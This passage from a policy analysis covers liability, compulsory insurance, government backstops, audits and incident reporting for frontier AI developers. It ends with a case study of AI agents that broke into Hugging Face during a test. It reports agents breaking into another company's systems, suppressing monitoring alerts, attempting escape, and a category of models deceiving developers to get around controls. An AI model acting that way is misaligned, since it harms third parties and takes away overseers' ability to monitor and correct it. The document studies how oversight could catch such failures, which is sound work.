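Legislators must also decide what counts as one contributor. Nuclear law treats some groups of small reactors as a single reactor, so a plant with six 120-megawatt units would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million. In an AI law, charging per company would encourage mergers, and charging per model would encourage developers to call several models one. A charge based on computing power or AI revenue would be harder to avoid.

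Shared residual liability would also tie competitors' finances together, by making each company pay for part of the harm from its rivals' catastrophic failures. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) argues that this would encourage developers to monitor one another, share safety technology and perhaps form a mutual. Many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves through mutuals, although they compete for clients. That is encouraging, but under shared residual liability one company's catastrophic failure would produce claims against all the others, which doesn't usually happen when a law firm gives bad advice.

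### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares a poorly designed insurance mandate with a better one.

| Choice | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure? | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Against what? | Many harms, including small product failures | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
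| Can the insurer exclude major risks? | Yes | No, including weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure and systemic risks from AI agents |
| Who can provide the cover? | Almost any insurer, including a captive | A financially strong insurer, with no pure captives |

Insurers could probably supply the cover required by the broad mandate. Several would compete for the new market, sell small policies and learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers, however, would use captives (insurers they own), and other insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could. Businesses might get clearer cover for ordinary AI mistakes, but the mandate would hardly affect how a frontier developer trains its next model.

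The narrow mandate would make an insurer examine the dangerous part of the business. With billions at stake and no past catastrophes to learn from, the insurer would have to study how one might happen.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. By comparison, a nuclear site with one reactor pays about 0.2% of its limit. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At the rates insurers gave him, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The expected claims on Kestrel's policy would be only 0.002 × $2 billion, or $4 million, so most of the price would be a charge for uncertainty, unless the insurer thought Kestrel was far more dangerous than the example assumes.

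A high price could still encourage safety if the insurer offered a proportionate discount. Suppose it charged Kestrel 8% of the $2 billion cover, or $160 million, and halved the price in return for the safety work. Kestrel would save $80 million on premiums, and its expected loss of assets would fall by $50 million. The $130 million total could pay for many precautions, but not the $300 million one. A $2 billion policy is large only by the standards of today's market, and its main benefit would come from inspections and conditions of cover.

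To fill the gap in supply, Trout proposes letting developers form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. The government would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, in which ordinary insurers have to share the risk, if the developers fail to agree. The association would charge higher premiums than the mutual and probably invest less in preventing losses. Either way, one specialised insurer would cover all frontier developers and gain from safety work that helps all of them. A LawAI post gives a similar example, in which the insurer of a whole street gains from fireproofing.

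A mutual with five members would need oversight, though. If each member put in $400 million, a single $2 billion claim would use up all of the mutual's money, so it would need reinsurance or the right to collect more from its members. A new mutual might also struggle to earn the strong financial rating that Trout wants the law to require. And members could vote for low premiums and lenient inspections, so the mutual might begin to resemble a shared captive. A regulator should review its prices and appoint some of its directors.

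The liability rule would also affect this insurer's behaviour. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered every company could save money by keeping industry standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive, because the insurer pays even when its customer met those standards.

### When nobody will insure a developer

Insurers might refuse every developer because they don't understand the risk, or they might refuse only Kestrel because its safeguards are poor. The law should treat these cases differently.

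If no developer can buy insurance, a strict mandate would halt frontier AI development by accident. A legislature that wants a halt should vote for it openly. Otherwise, the law should at first require only as much coverage as insurers can supply, then raise the requirement on fixed dates while the government prepares a mutual or joint underwriting association.

If insurers cover four developers but refuse a fifth, Kestrel, the refusal is useful information about its risk. Kestrel should have to stop the activities that need insurance until it fixes the problem that led to the refusal. But if there is only one insurer, its refusal has much the same effect as taking away Kestrel's licence, and a mutual insurer run by Kestrel's rivals might refuse for commercial reasons. Kestrel should get written reasons and a quick appeal to a public regulator. The regulator could overrule an unfair refusal,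 but it shouldn't force an insurer to cover a dangerous developer at an ordinary price.

### Insurers instead of auditors chosen by developers

The AI Frontiers essay against letting developers hire their own referees favors compulsory liability insurance because an insurer can lose its own money if it misjudges the risk.

In the earlier example, the lenient auditor earned $2 million a year from Osprey, while the 1% chance of a disaster cost it only an expected $200,000. An insurer that sold Osprey a $2 billion policy would face expected claims of $20 million a year from the same danger, so it would lose money if it set a low price to keep Osprey's business.

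This is a real advantage, but it applies only to losses up to the policy limit. With a $2 billion limit, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $500 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. It would rather prevent two $2 billion accidents than one $500 billion disaster. If several insurers competed, developers could also shop for a lenient one, much as they could shop for an auditor. The insurer would probably have to hire the same scarce evaluators to inspect the company.

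So insurance can correct some of an auditor's incentives, but it can't replace an examination that covers harms no policy will pay for.

### Government as the insurer of last resort

Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop for AI liability, according to the Hindustan Times. The government could act as a reinsurer, paying part of an insurer's claims, or it could indemnify developers, covering their liability above some amount.

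The US terrorism insurance programme is a form of reinsurance. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress created the programme the next year through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers that sell certain kinds of business policy must offer terrorism cover, although customers don't have to buy it. After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for those policies. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until total losses reach $100 billion.

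For example, an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums has a $200 million deductible. If an attack costs it $700 million, it pays the first $200 million plus 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million and can recover some or all of this later through a surcharge on policies. The programme helped bring cover back, but the government charges nothing in advance for its promise to pay.

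The think tank FDD (2025) wants a federal reinsurance programme for cyberattacks because one attack can hit an insurer's customers everywhere at once. An AI fault could do the same. FDD says the programme would carry no risk to taxpayers, but that seems too optimistic, because the government would be promising to pay after a disaster that might also damage the insurers.

A backstop like this can weaken the insurer's incentive to demand safety. Suppose Kestrel's insurer sells it a $20 billion policy. Without a backstop, halving Kestrel's risk saves the insurer $20 million a year. Now suppose the insurer bears the first $2 billion of a loss and 20% of the other $18 billion, and the government bears the rest. The insurer's largest possible loss falls to $5.6 billion, so halving the risk saves it only $5.6 million a year. It can then afford only a much smaller discount and fewer inspections.

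A risk-based fee can restore the missing incentive. The government bears $14.4 billion of the loss, so a fair yearly fee would be 0.002 × $14.4 billion, or $28.8 million. If the government halved the fee when Kestrel did the safety work, it and the insurer could together offer the full $20 million discount. The deductible and the insurer's 20% share keep private money at risk. The government also needs the right to inspect Kestrel and withdraw its promise, because otherwise it would be relying on an insurer with much less at stake.

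Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, prefers an indemnity to reinsurance because the government could then charge the developer directly. Developers would have to join the indemnity program, and pay a fee for every training run, once a model exceeded a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of training operations multiplied by the efficiency of the method. For example, a run of 10^26 operations with a method twice as efficient as the standard one would count as 2 × 10^26.

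One advantage of the fee is that the developer pays it before making the model. But if the fee depended only on effective compute, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large training runs, so it would discourage scale without rewarding better safeguards. The government should add discounts for precautions that its inspectors can verify.

The US Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, so taxpayers would ultimately bear the whole loss from an accident. The department can still fine contractors for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowingly breaking the rules. An AI indemnity without similar penalties would remove much of a developer's reason to be careful.

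Flat-fee compensation funds are the worst model. Trout's example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. The fund can compensate victims, but a careful company contributes at the same rate as a careless one. He thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### Would the price be guesswork?

AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge. If experts put Kestrel's yearly chance of a disaster between 0.02% and 2%, the expected yearly claims on a $2 billion policy would range from $400,000 to $40 million.

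Trout answers that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty, and that insurers can still set conditions for coverage and charge developers more if they operate on a larger scale.

These replies support a mandate that relies more on inspections than on premiums, which remain an unreliable measure of danger. A low premium might only mean that the insurer was inexperienced, so regulators shouldn't accept it as evidence that a model is safe.

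### Would insurers lobby against safety rules?

An insurer can reduce its claims by making accidents rarer or by lobbying to make it harder to sue. Trout gives three reasons not to worry too much about the lobbying. Lawyers for injured people lobby too, courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had much influence on them.

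That evidence concerns the right to sue, but insurers have sometimes supported stricter safety rules. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags because airbags could reduce injury claims. An insurer covering every frontier AI developer might similarly want them all to secure their models.

A mutual insurer is more worrying because the developers would own it. They could oppose a costly rule through their own lobbyists and again through an insurer that sounded independent. The law could require a mutual to disclose its lobbying and to give regulators its inspection findings, even those that supported a stricter rule.

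### Would a mandate displace direct regulation?

Legislators might decide that insurers are handling AI safety and stop paying for public experts. Trout accepts that this is a serious danger and says it needs a paper of its own. He answers in part that private rules often work better when companies expect government to step in, and that insurers can test precautions that government later makes compulsory.

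In the nuclear industry, Congress never treated insurance as a substitute for a licence. The NRC licenses and inspects reactors even though every operator has liability insurance. It also requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, so that the owner can pay to make a damaged reactor safe and clean it up.

An AI insurance mandate could follow that example by funding public inspectors in the same law and stating that insurance doesn't satisfy any other safety duty. If Congress could pass only one of the two, it should choose direct regulation, because a regulator can stop a model that could cause harm far beyond any insurance policy's limit.

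## Making the layers work together

Oversight can fail even when each organization involved does its job well, because one organization's findings may never reach the people who could use them. For example, an underwriter can't reward a developer for a good audit she never sees, and a regulator can't act on a weakness that only a verifier knows about.

### What each layer gives the next

| What passes | From | To | How it can fail | Warning sign |
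|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit findings | Auditors | Underwriters | The developer keeps the report secret, or the report has nothing an insurer can price | Developers with very different audits pay similar premiums |
| Incident reports | Developers | Insurers estimating losses | The legal definition leaves out most incidents, or one agency keeps the reports to itself | Victims or journalists reveal incidents first |
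| Public standards | Government and industry bodies | Courts deciding what care was reasonable | A court accepts an outdated standard as proof of care | Developers win cases over dangers the standard doesn't mention |
| Verifier findings | Licensed verifiers | The regulator who issues orders | The regulator can act only in an emergency | The same weakness appears in two reports in a row |

An audit helps an underwriter only if the auditor measures what the underwriter needs to know. In the earlier example, Kestrel's agents tried to escape ten times a year and one attempt in ten succeeded. An auditor could check both figures, but a report with only a conclusion that Kestrel follows its framework would leave them out. Underwriters should therefore have a say in what auditors measure. But a developer will show an auditor less if it expects a bad report to raise its premium. Underwriters can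 reduce this problem by charging little for a fault that the developer disclosed and fixed, and much more for one it hid.

Incident reports have a different weakness in that insurers may see too few of them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an underwriter who counted only the public incidents would estimate about a third of the true rate. With the rest of the loss model unchanged, the underwriter would charge about $340 million when a fair premium was $1 billion.

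In court, a victim can use a standard to show that a developer was careless, and a developer can use it to show that it took care. But if a standard requires monitoring and doesn't require anyone to respond to alerts, a developer that ignored an alert could truthfully claim to have met it. Courts should therefore treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as proof, and whoever writes the standard should revise it after each serious incident.

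A verifier's finding is most useful before the danger becomes urgent. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to give government more ways to make companies close known gaps early. A regulator could start by setting a deadline for fixing the gap, then impose daily fines, then restrict the relevant activity, and suspend the model only if those steps failed.

### When a safe harbour undercuts insurance

A safe harbour gives developers a reason to meet a standard but can remove their reason to exceed it. Suppose Osprey can do no extra safety work, do enough to earn a certificate, or go further. The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars a year. In the last column, the law blocks 80% of claims against a certified developer.

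| Osprey's choice | Cost of the work | Expected claims | Total cost, no safe harbour | Total cost, safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Enough for a certificate | 50 | 300 | 350 | 110 |
| Further work | 110 | 200 | 310 | 150 |

Without a safe harbour, Osprey's cheapest choice is to do more work than the certificate requires. A safe harbour cuts what that extra work saves in claims to $20 million, which is less than the $60 million it costs, so Osprey stops at the certificate.

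The safe harbour also reduces the demand for insurance. If Osprey is certified, the safe harbour cuts the expected claims against it from $300 million to $60 million, so Osprey has less reason to buy a policy. If it bought one anyway, the insurer would have only a fifth as much reason to inspect.

A weaker safe harbour avoids most of this. The further work prevents $100 million of claims, so it still pays for itself if the law blocks less than 40% of them. A legislature won't know that threshold for real developers, which is a good reason to start with mild protection, such as letting a jury hear about the audit. Strong protection is defensible when a standard is so good that going beyond it achieves little, but no AI standard is close to that yet. Legislators who still choose strong protection should ask for something in return. Nuclear operators, for example, got a cap on liability but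 had to carry insurance and give up most of their legal defences.

### Secrecy, subpoenas and preemption

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report of a security weakness could help an attacker. But secrecy also keeps findings from other overseers. California's frontier AI law, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public records requests. It lets officials share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list insurers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of the models they use internally. A warning about national security could therefore stay with a state agency that can't act on it.

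Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some reports. This would work better with 500 developers than with five, because with so few, readers could often guess which company had the incident. It may be more practical to give different groups different amounts of detail. The regulator would see everything, the developer's underwriter would see what affects the price of insurance, and the public would see the number and type of incidents.

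Investigators can also make it harder for auditors to get information. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes a subpoena to OpenAI for the name of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Alabama needs witnesses, but staff who expect their names to end up with a prosecutor may stop writing concerns down. Investigators could ask for the concerns first, and for names only where they need to interview someone. Staff also need legal protection. As Brundage points out, a lack of whistleblowers is better evidence that nothing is wrong when employees can speak safely.

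Federal preemption can cut off information that several layers of oversight rely on. If Congress displaced state reporting laws before federal officials were ready to receive reports, insurers would lose data for their loss models and standard-setters would lose warnings. Waiting until the federal duty takes effect may not prevent this, because an agency can have a legal duty but no staff to carry it out. State rules should lapse only after the federal agency has shown that it can collect and investigate reports.

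### Three checks that may be no better than one

Suppose a developer has 1,000 serious faults. An auditor catches 60% of them, a verifier 50% and an insurer's inspector 40%. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

If the checks are independent, the verifier is as likely to find a fault the auditor missed as any other. Of 1,000 faults, the auditor misses 400, the verifier catches half of those, and the inspector catches 40% of the remaining 200. That leaves 120 faults, or 12% of the total (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6).

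Now suppose all three use the same tests and read the same documents, so the verifier and the inspector find only faults that the auditor has already found. The auditor still misses 400 faults, and the other two catch none of them, so the three checks together miss 40%, the same share as the auditor alone.

In that second case, raising the auditor's detection rate from 60% to 70% would reduce the share of faults missed to 30%. Replacing the inspector with an independent one who catches only 30% of what the auditor misses would reduce it to 28%. A mediocre check that catches faults the others miss can therefore help more than improving the best check.

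AI auditors, verifiers and regulators are likely to miss the same problems because they could draw on the same few experts and all depend on the developer's records. According to the lawsuit covered in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If all three overseers relied on those alerts, they would miss the same misconduct.

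Officials can measure how much two oversight bodies' findings overlap by planting flaws in a model. Suppose one body finds 12 of 20 planted flaws and the other finds 10. If their detections are independent, about 6 flaws should be found by both (20 × 0.6 × 0.5). If the first body also found all 10 of the second's, the second has added nothing. Twenty flaws is a small sample, so officials would have to repeat the test.

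People may also check less carefully because they expect someone else to catch what they miss. If the three independent detection rates fell to 40%, 30% and 20%, the checks would together miss 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34% of the faults. If the auditor and the verifier worked carefully without the inspector, they would miss only 20%. Each body should therefore write down its conclusions before seeing anyone else's, and state which facts it checked itself.

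Brundage hopes for several independent sources of pressure on developers, including customers, investors, insurers and government contracts, partly because it is harder to capture them all. Having several sources protects against one becoming lenient but not against bad evidence, since an insurer, a bank and a government department that all relied on one audit would repeat its mistakes.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

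During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI's staff got in touch.

The rogue AI attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. These dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to notice the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs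 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

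The limits on what the researchers could study mattered more than the redactions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. The public therefore got a detailed independent account of the agents but not of the managers responsible for them.

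Authorities mostly asked questions:

- On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers, as announced in Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Their letter also told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026). A letter can't force a company to stop.
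- On 10 August an official from California's emergency services office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law.
- On 24 August Alabama Attorney General (2026) Steve Marshall announced his subpoena.
- California served a subpoena on 30 September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also noted reports of a wider federal inquiry by the FTC.
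- Delaware's subpoena followed in November, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
- On 16 November California sued, asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The law on reporting AI incidents didn't cover this one because it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials may not be able to judge any of this until they have the report. OpenAI now wants a stricter version of California's law, according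 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California's lawsuit instead relies on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The fines could be trivial. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. A different count could produce a much larger fine, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That argument supports a rule covering all the laboratories more than it supports leaving OpenAI alone.

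It is still unclear who will pay for the intrusion. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate it, and the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, found no public disclosure of an insurance claim by OpenAI or Hugging Face and doubts that ordinary policies clearly cover the loss. Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems. But unless Hugging Face recovers its costs, it will have paid for part of OpenAI's mistake.

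### What other overseers could have changed

A licensed verifier could have asked who read OpenAI's alerts and who had the authority to stop a test. Because the warning signs lasted for weeks, it would have had a realistic chance of finding the weakness in time, unless it came only twice a year to write a report. It could certainly have done more afterwards, when a legal right of access would have let it examine the company's decisions, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar proposal, in which outside researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and could run the models involved.

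An insurer could have made constant monitoring a condition of cover, but it is less likely that one would have, because the AI policies on sale weren't designed for a developer losing control of its agents, and the financial harm turned out to be limited. An insurer could have been more useful after July, by compensating Hugging Face quickly and requiring better monitoring from every other developer it covered. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, so OpenAI wasn't the only developer that needed better monitoring.

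Emergency powers would have come too late to prevent the intrusion, because the attack peaked a week before OpenAI discovered its own role. A regulator could still have turned the states' request into an order and suspended similar tests, whereas OpenAI itself chose to pause some training for two weeks. But the FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which a regulator might have struggled to show when no one was injured. An ordinary order to fix the monitoring would have suited the problem better. With a verifier's report on the earlier warning signs, a regulator could have issued that order before July.

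### What to build first

The bodies that supply information should come before those that depend on it. Some of the work can overlap, but a sensible order would be:

1. Start with incident reporting, protection for employees who speak up, public testers and the power to issue orders. None of these needs a private market. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an incident is likely to change what officials know about the risks, even if nobody got hurt. A developer could send a short notice at once and the details later. Legislators can clarify liability at this stage too, since the courts already exist.
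2. Add compulsory audits, with a legal right of access and written standards for auditors to apply. The regulator should assign the auditors and pay them from pooled fees from the start, before developers get used to choosing their own.
3. License verifiers once public examiners can test them. Otherwise the government would have to trust an applicant's description of its own methods.
4. Require insurance when underwriters have incident reports, audits and clear liability rules to work with.
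5. Consider safe harbours and preemption last, because both take away a protection that already exists.

Industry bodies can already share warnings about threats, but they will need outside pressure before they can punish a member.

Developers will probably ask for the legal protection, which is the last step, to come first as a condition of supporting the rest. A legislature can put every step in one bill and still delay the protection until the agency has proved that it can do its job.

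In the first years legislators should measure things that happen more often than disasters:

- How often does the developer report an incident before a victim, employee or journalist reveals it?
- How long does a developer take to notice an incident?
- How many weaknesses in one verifier's report are still there in the next?
- When officials plant flaws, how many does each body find that the others miss?
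- How much less does a developer with a good audit pay for insurance than one with a bad audit?

Reported incidents will probably rise at first as companies start looking for them and officials start asking about them. Legislators shouldn't treat that rise as proof that developers have become more careless. A later fall would be encouraging only if overseers were still finding the planted flaws as well as before.
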